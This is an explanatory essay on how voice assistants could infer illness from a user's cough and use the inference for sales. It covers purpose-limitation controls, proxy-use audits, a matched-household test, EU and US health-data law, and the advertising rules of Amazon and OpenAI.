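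Short retention limits the damage when other controls fail. If the system deletes a tag and all its copies after the conversation, it cannot use the tag to choose next week's offers. Deletion does not remove what a model has already learned from the tag.

A log can record which program read the tag, when, and for what declared purpose. The log should leave out the tag itself, or it will become another health record. An auditor then has to work out from the log what each program was really doing.

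Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, say an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. They imagine a doctor who sends a patient's X-ray to a practice he owns. An auditor can rule out treatment as the purpose if the X-ray already showed what was wrong, because sending it added nothing to the diagnosis. If sending it did help, the auditor cannot tell whether the doctor wanted to treat the patient or make money, because both motives would produce the same action.

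The same applies to a smart speaker's log. The log might show auction software reading the tag while the woman asks about the weather, a step that no sensible plan for answering her would include. But an offer of lozenges that helps her and earns a commission could have been made for either purpose.

### A recommender that never names the illness

These controls are simplest to apply when the inference is a separate item, such as a tag. But a recommender could work without one, by learning to predict what the woman will buy from her request, the time and an embedding of her voice. If hoarse customers had bought lozenges more often than others, the trained recommender would score lozenges higher for similar voices. It would do this without producing a health label such as "sore throat", so engineers who searched for one wouldn't find it.

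The most direct way to enforce a limit is to exclude the input. Amazon could label the recording itself, rather than the tag, and bar the recommender from using the audio or anything computed from it except the transcript. This would prevent much of the forbidden use, and engineers could check compliance. But the transcript and the order history contain *proxies*, which are pieces of information that predict the forbidden one.

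A request for soup could be a better proxy for a cold than the speaker's voice. Suppose that 3% of speakers have a cold, as in the earlier example, and that 20% of them ask for soup, as do 2% of well people (the soup figures are invented). Among 1,000 speakers, 6 ill people and about 19 well people would ask for soup, so about 24% of those who ask would have a cold, compared with about 7% of those the voice classifier flagged. This proxy would miss four in five ill people, but a late-night order or a request for a humidifier might help identify some of them.

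Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) showed in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* that a model can use proxies for an input that engineers have removed. They trained a model to predict income from US census data on about 48,000 adults, leaving out marital status. The model relied on relationship status, which was nearly equivalent. When they removed that field too and retrained the model, it combined age, sex and capital losses into a new, weaker proxy for marriage.

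To find such cases, the researchers split a program into an intermediate calculation and everything that follows. The program makes *proxy use* of a protected fact, such as illness, if:

association(intermediate result, protected fact) ≥ ε

influence(intermediate result, final output) ≥ δ

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and people choose the thresholds ε and δ. For the cough, the first condition means that some calculation inside the recommender predicts who is ill. The second means that this calculation affects what the recommender offers. A model that could infer illness but did not use that inference would pass.

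The researchers' software searches a program for calculations that meet both conditions and rewrites them. In one experiment, the repaired model's agreement with the original fell steadily as the removed proxy's influence grew. A company that profits from a strong proxy for illness would therefore lose more by removing it.

Someone still has to decide which proxies are acceptable. In a model that predicted school grades, low study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but Datta and colleagues considered it a fair input because studying plainly affects grades. By the same reasoning, a recommender could use a request for soup, which also predicts a cold, to suggest stock cubes, but using it to suggest lozenges is harder to justify.

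The method has serious limits for a home assistant. The researchers' software handled decision trees and linear models but not deep learning, which a recommender that used voices would probably need. It could also miss many weak proxies that were strong when combined. An auditor also has to know who was ill to measure the association with illness. Amazon could recruit volunteers who reported their colds, which would be better than diagnosing its customers for an audit meant to show that it doesn't use such diagnoses.

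### A policy for the cough

The policy below is stricter than the open offer in the earlier comparison because it forbids any offer triggered by a cough. The woman would occasionally miss a welcome suggestion, but outsiders could test whether the assistant follows the rule, since any effect of coughing on offers would be a breach.

| Part of the policy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Respond to a cough during the current conversation |
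| Allowed inputs | Sound from the current request, if the system recognises an adult who has switched the feature on |
| Allowed outputs | A remark that it heard a cough, free advice that names no product, or a shorter reply |
| Forbidden recipients | Advertising auctions, product rankings, pricing systems, customer profiles, outside developers, and the training data for any of these |
| Retention | Delete the tag when the conversation ends, or after ten minutes if that is sooner; keep the access log, without the tag, for 90 days |
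| Request for medicine | Search the shop using her words and not the tag |
| Breach | Coughing changes which products she is offered, their order or their price |

If the woman asks for cough drops, her words are a new input with a new purpose. The shop receives "cough drops" and gives her the results it would give anyone who used those words.

Her order also suggests that she has a cold, as the earlier sales figures showed, so it needs its own label. Amazon could use the order for delivery, refunds and accounts, but not to advertise vitamins.

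Information-flow control can also close the loophole described earlier, in which the assistant asks the user whether her throat hurts and her answer loses the protection that the inference had. The system chose the question because of the tag, so her answer should carry the tag's restriction.

### Matched households with and without a cough

The test extends the experiment suggested earlier, in which researchers play recorded requests to new accounts and add a cough to some of the requests. It uses pairs of households that differ only in coughing, and each household has its own account and speaker. For two weeks, every household makes the same requests for recipes, music and the weather. In one household of each pair, chosen at random, some recordings include a cough just after the wake word. In the other, they include the sound of a scraping chair, equally long and loud, so that noise alone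 cannot explain a difference.

The testers record every spoken offer, screen suggestion, e-mail and web advertisement during those two weeks and the two that follow. The main result is:

*D* = share of coughing households offered a cold remedy − share of other households offered one

Under the policy, *D* should be zero apart from chance. Free advice may differ between the groups, because the policy allows it.

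If 5% of households would get such an offer anyway and coughing raised this to 10%, the testers would need about 430 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If coughing raised it to 20%, about 75 would be enough. These calculations treat the groups as independent, so matching households closely might reduce the numbers somewhat.

Suppose 43 of 430 coughing households got an offer, compared with 22 of the 430 others. *D* would be 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 8.4, which would be good evidence of a breach. If 22 households in each group got an offer, the interval would run from about −3 to +3 points, so coughing might still have a small effect.

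At the end of the test, every household asks for cough drops, and the testers compare the products and prices. This would catch a company that made no unsolicited offers but charged people more when they sounded ill.

Random assignment also helps against deliberate concealment. Datta and colleagues imagine a retailer that targets pregnant customers but also sends baby advertisements to people who aren't pregnant and never look at them, so that its overall figures show no link with pregnancy. In the household test, a similar trick would fail if the accounts looked like those of active customers, because the cough would still change their offers.

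Since all the households make the same requests, the test cannot detect whether a company uses requests for things like soup as a proxy for illness. The testers could add soup and humidifier requests to half of each group and see whether these requests lead to remedy offers. A company might also recognise the test accounts or ignore coughs played through a loudspeaker, so an auditor should compare the results with the company's own labels and logs.

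### When the purpose is "improving your experience"

Purpose limits fail if the company picks a broad enough purpose. A notice might say that Amazon uses recordings for "improving your experience", and an offer of lozenges could arguably do that. Even a flawless tracking system would then pass the tag to the shop, because it enforces a broad purpose as readily as a narrow one. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) identifies part of the problem, which is that such systems usually treat a purpose as an identifier with no meaning.

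EU data protection law may already reject vaguely worded purposes. According to Hunton, a law firm, the Article 29 Working Party's 2013 opinion criticised "improving users' experience" and "marketing purposes" as too generic. The opinion interpreted the directive that preceded the GDPR, but both contain the same requirement that purposes be specified and explicit. The opinion was non-binding guidance, so a regulator would still have to act against a company that ignored it.

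A more practical reply is to define a purpose by what the system may produce and who may receive it. The household test can show whether the woman's cough changed an offer, but nobody can test whether the offer improved her experience in general.

Limiting an inference to a narrow purpose can prevent uses that would benefit the people the limit protects. For example, the policy above would stop Amazon from training its speech recogniser on hoarse voices to help Alexa understand people with colds. A separate purpose could allow this training if the speaker agrees and the recogniser outputs only words.

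Research could become another broad purpose. The GDPR already treats further use of data for scientific research as not incompatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed by the European Commission, would treat such use as compatible regardless of the Article 6(4) factors, according to the text reproduced by Compliance & Risks. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package's wide definition of research could cover commercial AI development.

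A Council of the EU paper from the 2026 negotiations suggested a definition of research that would require independence, a contribution to the public interest and verifiable results. A private lozenge recommender would have trouble meeting it. Even if training a model on old coughs counted as research, using that model to sell lozenges to a woman who had just coughed would be a new use of her data, for a purpose other than research.

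## What the law says about inferred health and emotion

Purpose limitation applies to every kind of personal data, but health data often gets stronger protection. In the EU, Amazon would probably need the coughing woman's explicit consent before tagging her with a "sore throat". In much of the United States, it could probably use the tag without asking her, unless it had promised otherwise. No court appears to have ruled on an assistant that sells remedies to people who cough, so both answers are extrapolations from rules made for other situations.

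### Inferred illness under the GDPR

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, including data about health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Health data covers mental as well as physical health. A label of depression would therefore count as health data, and months of records showing that someone sounded sad might too, but a label of boredom probably would not.

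The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has twice rejected arguments similar to one Amazon could make, that the woman gave it only a sound and no health data. The 2022 case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian law on declarations of interest. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* explains that these declarations, which included information about a person's spouse or partner, were published online. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation even if the declaration never mentions it. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" belongs to the special categories.

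The other case, C-21/23, is closer to the cough drops example. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon's marketplace, and a rival pharmacist sued him for handling customers' health data without their consent. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) held that a customer's name, address and order were health data, because anyone could connect the person with what the medicine treats.

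Several parts of the reasoning would apply to a status tag. Data counts as health data if someone can learn about a person's health from it through "collation or deduction". A certain degree of probability is enough, so it did not matter that a customer might be buying for somebody else. The prohibition applies even if the information is wrong and the company did not want health information. Amazon therefore could not argue that its tags were too unreliable to be health data, even if most of the people it flagged were well, as in the earlier example.

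The ruling covers medicines that only pharmacies may sell, so it does not cover the many cough drops sold in supermarkets. The court's reasoning still applies fairly well to throat lozenges, since they have a recognised therapeutic use, but much less well to the ingredients for chicken soup.

Lawyers disagree about how far the principle goes. In the pharmacy case, the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, concluded that such orders were not health data, but Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* notes that the judges departed from his opinion. Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data* says it is unclear where to draw the line after the 2022 ruling. On the widest reading, every recording of a hoarse voice is health data, even if Amazon only transcribes it, and no assistant could operate without explicit consent.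 Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator has taken a narrower approach, based on how certain an inference is and whether the company draws it deliberately. A "sore throat" tag is a deliberate inference, so it would probably count as health data on either reading.

### Which exceptions Amazon could use

Amazon would need both an ordinary legal basis for processing personal data and one of the exceptions in Article 9. A contract or a company's "legitimate interests" can often provide the legal basis, but Article 9 has no general exception for either.

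Explicit consent is the most obvious way to make the processing lawful. According to the CJEU, the company must describe the processing and its purposes accurately and understandably. Accepting Alexa's general terms would probably not meet that standard. The healthcare exception covers treatment under national law or a contract with a health professional, and a shopping assistant does not provide such treatment.

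Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that people do not make their interests public just by visiting a website. Coughing in one's own kitchen is less public than that, so the exception probably does not cover the woman's cough, though Amazon might argue that she coughed openly beside a microphone.

A company that breaks Article 9 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The pharmacy ruling also allows EU countries to let businesses sue competitors that breach the GDPR. Germany does so, and its Federal Court of Justice ruled against the pharmacist in March 2025. A German chemist that lost lozenge sales to Alexa might therefore be able to sue Amazon even if no customer complained.

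### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus could weaken these protections, but its GDPR amendments were not law in December 2026. The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October. "New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns", in *The Brussels Times*, reports that negotiations with the European Parliament would begin once the Parliament had agreed its own position.

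One provision, Article 88bis, would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems argues that this could permit personalised advertising without consent if a company uses AI to do it, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. That is a real risk for ordinary data, but Amazon would still need an exception under Article 9 for a health tag.

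The package also contains a new exception for sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council has added safeguards to it. In the European Commission's original draft, companies using the exception had to try to keep sensitive data out of their systems and to stop any that remained from influencing the output. An exception on those terms might cover coughs accidentally captured in training recordings, but it would not suit a system built to detect coughs.

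The amendments could also affect what advertisers receive. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add an article on pseudonymised data, which identifies people only by codes. The same data could be personal for one company but not for an independent recipient that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. Critics cited by The Paypers say this narrows the definition. If they are right, a lozenge maker that received a "sore throat" tag attached to a device number might argue that the GDPR did not apply to the tag.

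### Whether the advertising ban reaches a speaker

Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data, even if the user consents. Profiling here means automated processing that evaluates a person, including their health, and it does not require a stored history. An ad auction that used a woman's cough from ten seconds earlier could therefore break the rule, although the advertising industry might call it contextual advertising.

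The ban covers only online platforms, which store information that users supply and distribute it to the public. Amazon's store qualifies because outside merchants list products there. Alexa is harder to classify, since it answers one household at a time.

Amazon could argue that a private spoken reply is not distribution to the public. A regulator could reply that Alexa is another interface to Amazon's store, because the act defines a platform's interface to include any software. The regulator's argument seems the better one when Alexa reads out a listing from the store, but it is weaker when Alexa plays an advertisement for a restaurant. No court appears to have decided either case.

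The ban also applies only to advertisements that someone pays the platform to show. If Amazon recommended its own lozenges without payment from a brand, the Digital Services Act would probably not stop it, though Article 9 of the GDPR still might.

### Manipulation and emotion under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that these and the act's other original bans took effect on 2 February 2025.

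Both bans require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. Persuading a tired woman to buy an $8 supplement would not normally meet that test, although the act's introductory text says that harm can accumulate over time. The ban on exploitation also doesn't cover a cold, which is neither a disability nor a social or economic situation. It could apply more easily to an assistant that promoted payday loans to people in debt.

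An older EU directive on unfair commercial practices may be more useful. Regulators applying it may consider whether a seller has exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement. A sore throat might not be serious enough, but a bereavement that an assistant inferred from the customer's voice could be.

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, so it does not prevent a smart speaker at home from inferring that someone is sad. Other duties depend on whether a system identifies an emotion or a physical state. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), inferring anger from a raised voice is emotion recognition, but detecting the raised voice or identifying whether a person is sick is not. The draft's examples of emotion recognition include call-centre software that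 infers customers' feelings from tone and pitch, and watches that report a wearer's mood only to the wearer.

Claim 1 of Amazon's illness patent would therefore fall under two sets of rules. The "excited" tag would involve emotion recognition, and the "sore throat" tag might involve *biometric categorisation*, sorting people into groups using data about their bodies or behaviour. The draft treats this as high-risk when a system infers health, such as software that sorts patients by disease stage from the way they walk. An advertising system that infers only gender from someone's typing is not high-risk.

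Amazon might rely on an exemption for categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service. But the categorisation must also be strictly necessary for objective technical reasons, and Alexa can find a recipe without categorising people by whether they have a throat problem.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed these duties for biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

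### The duty to tell people they are being analysed

The Omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's duty to inform people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that this duty is in force. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the extra time for existing systems covers only the marking of AI-generated content.

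The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a *deployer*, the organisation that decides how to use a system, must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first exposure. People who use AI privately are not deployers, so if Amazon decided to analyse voices for its shop, the duty would fall on Amazon rather than on the household. The duty would apply whether Amazon analysed the recordings immediately or later.

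The notice can be text, speech or an icon. The Commission suggests a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras record visitors' faces to estimate their ages. Amazon does not control the entrance to a customer's kitchen, so it might need a spoken announcement or a light on the smart speaker. A notice in the account holder's app would not reach guests.

A notice under the AI Act need not explain why the system is operating. If Amazon analysed emotion to sell lozenges, the notice could disclose the analysis without mentioning the lozenges, though the GDPR would separately require Amazon to disclose the purpose. The European Commission stresses that giving the notice does not make the analysis lawful.

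### Why American medical privacy law rarely applies

The main US medical privacy law, known as HIPAA, covers health insurers, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, and companies that handle patient data for them. Whether it applies depends more on who holds the information than on how sensitive it is. If the woman told her doctor about her sore throat, HIPAA would protect her medical record, but it does not normally apply if a speaker infers the same thing and Amazon's general store uses it to sell her lozenges. It does normally apply to Amazon's pharmacy and medical clinics, because they provide healthcare.

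The FTC has partly filled this gap with its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it brought three cases over health data and advertising, and one over Alexa.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Money | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, a drug discount service | It told Facebook, Google and others about users' medicines and conditions, despite promising not to | $1.5 million penalty | No sharing of health data for advertising |
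| BetterHelp, an online therapy service | It gave Facebook, Snapchat and others e-mail addresses and answers to a health questionnaire after promising privacy | $7.8 million, for refunds | No sharing of health data for advertising |
| Premom, an ovulation app | It sent data about users' fertility to outside companies, including Google | $100,000 penalty, plus $100,000 to two states and Washington, D.C. | No sharing of health data for advertising |
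| Amazon (Alexa) | It kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour some deletion requests | $25 million penalty | Deletion of inactive child accounts, and no use of data subject to deletion requests to improve products |

Premom's conduct most resembles using a status tag. The app recorded users' activity as "events" whose names revealed what a woman had done, such as logging information about her fertility, and sent those names to other companies. In BetterHelp's case, the sensitive fact could be just that someone had been in therapy. Both companies could reveal something about people's health without sending out a medical record.

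All these cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning. The three advertising cases also involved outside companies, and most involved a broken promise. If Amazon kept a "sore throat" tag to itself, used it to sell the woman its own cough drops and disclosed the practice, the FTC would have a much harder case. It could call the practice unfair, but it would have to show a substantial injury that she could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. In its case against Cox Media, the FTC did argue that collecting people's voice data for advertising without adequate consent would be illegal.

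The FTC also enforces a Health Breach Notification Rule, which it used against GoodRx and Premom. When the agency updated the rule in 2024, it said health information could include inferences from purchases or location. But the rule covers companies that offer personal health records, so it probably doesn't apply to a general home assistant.

In *Gray v. Amazon*, customers objected to Amazon's use of Alexa voice data for advertising. A federal judge in Washington State dismissed their consumer protection claim in 2023 because Amazon's policies did not conceal the practice, and an appeals court agreed in 2024. The case did not concern health, but it suggests that a general disclosure can protect a company under American law where European law would require explicit consent.

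### Washington's health data law

Of American laws, Washington State's My Health My Data Act applies most directly to the cough example. It has covered most companies since March 2024. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future health, including information that a company infers from non-health data by machine learning or any other means. The act defines collecting data to include inferring it, so Amazon would be collecting health data when it created the tag.

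Amazon would need the woman's consent for a "sore throat" tag unless the tag was necessary for something she had requested. She asked for dinner, which does not require it. If she asked for cough drops, Amazon could process the order without further consent.

The state's attorney general has given the example of a retailer that used purchases to predict which shoppers were pregnant. The prediction is protected even though the purchases might not be. On that reasoning, a "sore throat" tag would be protected even if it came from requests for soup and a humidifier instead of a cough.

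Sharing health data requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. These requirements would make it very difficult to send the tag to bidders in an auction. The law is less clear if a lozenge maker pays to reach people with sore throats and Amazon selects them itself. Amazon would still need consent to infer the illness, but arguably not the signed authorisation, because the advertiser does not receive the tag.

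Washington's My Health My Data Act is unusual in letting people sue. WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025) notes that similar laws in Nevada and Connecticut do not allow this. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it in December 2025. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data, including health data, even with consent.

The first lawsuit under Washington's act, *Maxwell v. Amazon*, began on 10 February 2025 and concerns phones rather than speakers. According to Proskauer, the plaintiff alleges that Amazon collected location data through code in other companies' apps and used it for targeted advertising without proper consent. Location data can reveal a person's health, for example by showing visits to a clinic. Law360's *Maxwell et al v. Amazon.com Inc* reports that in May 2025 lawyers were still waiting for a court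 to interpret the act for the first time. No court appears to have settled since then how broadly the act defines health data.

A plaintiff also has to prove that the breach injured her business or property. A woman who bought a supplement because of an unlawful inference might cite the amount she overpaid. Someone who ignored an offer would find injury much harder to prove, even if the inference upset her.

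### What biometric laws protect

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to give written notice and obtain written permission before collecting a *voiceprint*, a measurement of a voice that can identify the speaker. It also bars companies from selling or otherwise profiting from people's biometric data. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent, or $5,000 if it is reckless or intentional. Texas has a similar law, which only its attorney general can enforce.

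These laws would clearly matter if Amazon used a voice ID to work out who had coughed. They are less useful against the health inference itself, because a label such as "sore throat" fits too many people to identify anyone. A plaintiff could argue that the system had to measure her voice to produce the label, but Amazon could reply that it kept nothing that could identify her. Biometric laws are therefore less likely to restrict cough detectors that are more anonymous.

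### Partners, guests and children

Amazon claims in Alexa's terms that they bind everyone who uses the account. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington considered that claim in *Garner v. Amazon*. Its March 2026 *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* distinguished people who had registered an Alexa device from those who only lived with one.

The judge, Robert Lasnik, dismissed the registrants' consumer protection claims. Amazon had disclosed that Alexa sometimes starts recording by mistake, and the plaintiffs produced no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading. But Lasnik let three people who had not registered a device pursue claims that accidental recordings broke wiretapping laws. They had not accepted Amazon's terms, and living with a device somebody else had bought did not bind them to those terms for these claims.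 Another man lost because he had authorised his wife to set up a device for them both.

The evidence suggested that each device made one to three accidental recordings a month, or about one in every hundred recordings. These could include a cough from a person who never spoke to Alexa.

The ruling would give the coughing woman little help, because she spoke to Alexa deliberately. Lasnik held that someone who gives Alexa a command implicitly consents to being recorded, whether or not they registered the device. But he decided only whether speakers had agreed to be recorded, not what Amazon could do with the recordings afterwards, so her implied consent would not count as consent to a health inference under the My Health My Data Act.

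The US District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that the state's wiretapping law does not treat non-verbal sounds as conversation, so recording only a guest's cough might not break it. But if Amazon inferred from the cough that the guest was ill, the state's health data law could apply. According to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington's My Health My Data Act* (2025), that law protects anyone whose health data a company collects in the state, so the guest wouldn't have to live there.

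In the EU, a company needs a separate legal exception to process a guest's health data, and the host cannot give explicit consent for the guest. The CJEU has made clear that a customer's order can reveal another person's health. If a man asks Alexa to order cough drops for his wife and names her, the order may be health data about her.

Children have further protection. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to people they are reasonably certain are minors, whatever data the profiling uses. In the United States, the federal law COPPA generally requires a parent's permission before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. The FTC makes an exception for a recording that a company uses only to carry out a child's spoken request and then deletes at once. A company that also analysed the recording for signs of illness could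 not rely on that exception. The law is less clear when the assistant mistakes a child for an adult, because Amazon might say it did not know a child was speaking.

### How four facts change the answer

The table starts with an adult account holder who has accepted only Alexa's general terms. Amazon infers that she has a sore throat, offers her its own cough drops without payment from a brand, and then deletes the sore-throat tag. Each later row changes one fact. The answers are predictions, because no court has decided these cases.

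| Fact | EU law | US federal law | Washington's health data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Probably unlawful without explicit consent | Probably lawful if it breaks no promise | Probably unlawful without consent |
| Amazon stores the tag | Still unlawful, and she can demand a copy and deletion | Riskier if Amazon said it would delete the tag | Still unlawful, and she can demand deletion |
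| A lozenge maker receives the tag | The maker also needs an exception from Article 9 | Closest to the GoodRx case | Needs separate consent to share, or a signed authorisation to sell |
| She agreed to this specific use | Probably lawful, but consent cannot permit platform advertising that uses the tag | Probably lawful | Lawful for the purposes she agreed to |
| The speaker is an adult guest | Needs the guest's own consent | No clear rule for the inference | Needs the guest's own consent |
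| The speaker is a young child | Probably needs a parent's consent, and platforms cannot profile known minors for advertising | Needs a parent's consent if Amazon knows the child is under 13 | Presumably needs a parent's consent |

In Europe and Washington State, creating the tag is itself regulated, so a company needs consent even if it deletes the tag quickly. Under U.S. federal law, whether the tag leaves the company and what the company has promised matter far more.

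### Questions no court has decided

It is unclear how these laws apply to a recommender like the one described earlier, which offers lozenges to people who sound hoarse without producing a health label. The CJEU would probably still classify the sound as health data, because a person could deduce an illness from it. Under the AI Act, Amazon could argue that the system had not assigned the woman to a category. In Washington State, it could argue that it had not processed anything to identify her health. A judge might reject these arguments because the system treats people differently when they sound ill, but legislators wrote the statutes with labels and scores in mind.

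Federal wiretapping law normally lets a company record a conversation in which it takes part, so recording deliberate requests to Alexa does not normally break that law. This permission does not apply if the company records in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Patients have used this exception to sue hospitals whose websites sent health information to advertisers, and judges have disagreed about whether it applies when the purpose was to make money. If Amazon recorded requests partly to make health inferences that state law prohibited, it could face the same argument.

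The US Constitution may also limit what states can ban. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in drug marketing. The court held that the law restricted speech based on its content and speaker. Amazon could argue that a rule against using a cough to choose an advertisement does the same. A state could reply that Vermont let many others use the records, whereas a consent rule like Washington's protects the person the data describes and covers more than marketing.

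## Business models and promises that keep health inferences out of sales

Where the law allows a company to use a person's cough to sell her things, the company can still choose not to. It can adopt a business model that earns nothing from the cough, or it can keep one that would profit from it and promise not to use the cough. A promise is usually easier to undo, because a company can rewrite a policy much faster than it can replace its main source of income.

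### What each business model still earns from a cough

A company that earns only subscription fees can still gain a little from the inference if a helpful remark about the woman's throat persuades her to renew, or if the company uses signs of illness to sell her a more expensive plan. Google offers health inferences as a product through its AI health coach. Eadicicco (2026), in *Google’s plan to win the AI health race*, reports that the coach identifies trends in people's sleep and workouts, and that many of the app's features require a subscription. This is less troubling than the offer of cough drops because subscribers have asked for the analysis.

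Paying for a subscription doesn't always remove advertising. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Go, the cheaper paid plan for its chatbot at $8 a month in the United States, would carry advertisements.

Amazon combines a subscription with a shop. An Alexa+ subscriber paying $19.99 a month brings in about $240 a year. In the earlier example, adding an unwanted supplement to the woman's order raised the seller's profit by $5. If the whole subscription fee is counted as profit, Amazon would lose money on such additions if they led more than about one in 48 of the affected buyers to cancel for a year. But customers can react to overpaying only if they notice it, and someone who gets Alexa+ through Prime would also have to give up Prime deliveries to cancel. Amazon would also still earn its usual retail margin or commission on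 anything the cough led her to buy.

Equal commissions would remove the financial reason to favour one product over another. If both brands in the earlier lozenge example had a margin of 0.60, the company's own brand would never outrank the better-suited rival, however much weight λ the assistant gave to profit. But the free advice about salt water would lose first place once λ passed about 0.08, instead of 0.14, because the rival's lozenges would earn the company more.

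The commission would also have to be a flat fee. With a 10% commission, the company would earn 90 cents on the woman's $9 order and $1.70 on the $17 order with the supplement. A flat fee per order removes that difference, but the company still earns nothing if she gargles instead of buying anything. And if the company makes one of the brands, it keeps the manufacturing profit on that brand regardless of the commission.

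A ban on selling in health contexts forbids the company to act on its incentive to sell but leaves that incentive in place. To apply the ban, the company's software has to infer which conversations concern someone's health, which is the kind of inference the company has promised not to sell. The company also earns money when the software misses a conversation about illness, and loses money when it wrongly flags a harmless one.

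A company that owns an assistant but no shop earns no retail margin and has no reason to prefer a house brand. But shops can pay it for referrals, and would probably pay more for customers who need something immediately. OpenAI, for example, has no shop like Amazon's, but it sells advertising.

| Arrangement | Incentive it removes | Revenue still tied to the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription only | Advertising, commissions and retail margin | Renewals and upgrades |
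| Subscription bundled with a shop | Some of the incentive to annoy customers | Retail margin, commissions and any advertising |
| Equal flat commissions | Favouring one outside product over another | A fee whenever a sale replaces free advice |
| Ban on selling in health contexts | None | Sales in any conversation classified as unrelated to health |
| Separate assistant and shop | Retail margin and house brands | Referral fees and advertising, unless a rule bans them |

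Subscription-only income comes closest to removing the incentive to use health inferences in sales. A company that chose separate ownership could get much the same result if it also refused payments from sellers, but it would then need to charge users or find other income.

### OpenAI's changing rules on health advertising

When OpenAI announced its plans for advertising in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, it said advertisements would not be eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It repeated this rule on 9 February in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), but said the exclusion applied "during our test" and that it would "expand responsibly" as its safeguards matured.

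The changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) lists seven revisions between the first version in March and the version of 20 November. In April, the company stopped blocking advertisements from medical, legal and financial advice by default, but kept sensitive conversations off limits. According to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, an OpenAI spokesperson gave general questions about exercise or diet as examples of contexts that might be acceptable. Marketing Brew compared the page with a copy archived on 29 April and found that OpenAI had also added "mental and personal health conversations" to the list of places where advertisements cannot run.

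The July revision clarified which health advertisers OpenAI might accept, and by August the page listed them by category. The November version lists nine categories, in which OpenAI approves advertisers case by case and only in the United States. They include hospitals, health insurance, medical tests and dietary supplements, but not cough drops or other over-the-counter medicines. So a company selling zinc supplements could apply to advertise, but one claiming that its lozenges treat sore throats apparently could not.

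In November, WebMD Ignite, a division of the health information company WebMD, was placing advertisements for hospitals in ChatGPT. AdExchanger reports that WebMD Ignite had tested about 100 variations for one medical centre's cardiology division. The company aims for general questions, such as how to understand heart health, and avoids referring to a user's own condition. OpenAI told AdExchanger that it shows no advertisements in a conversation where a health condition is "strongly implied", even if the user never names it.

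General and personal questions are hard to separate. WebMD Ignite also says a cardiology centre would want a particular message for people looking for a cardiologist. Many of those people presumably have a heart problem or fear they do, so a strict reading of "strongly implied" would exclude them.

OpenAI also describes the exclusion differently on different pages. The February announcement, updated in August, still excludes "health". The help page *Ads in ChatGPT* excludes "personal health". On the policy page, OpenAI excludes conversations about a "sensitive health condition" of the user, a relative or a close friend, and adds that a passing reference does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible. Someone who typed that she had a cold would be protected under the first two descriptions, but perhaps not under the third. The "strongly implied" standard does not appear on the policy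 page, so OpenAI could abandon it without editing that page.

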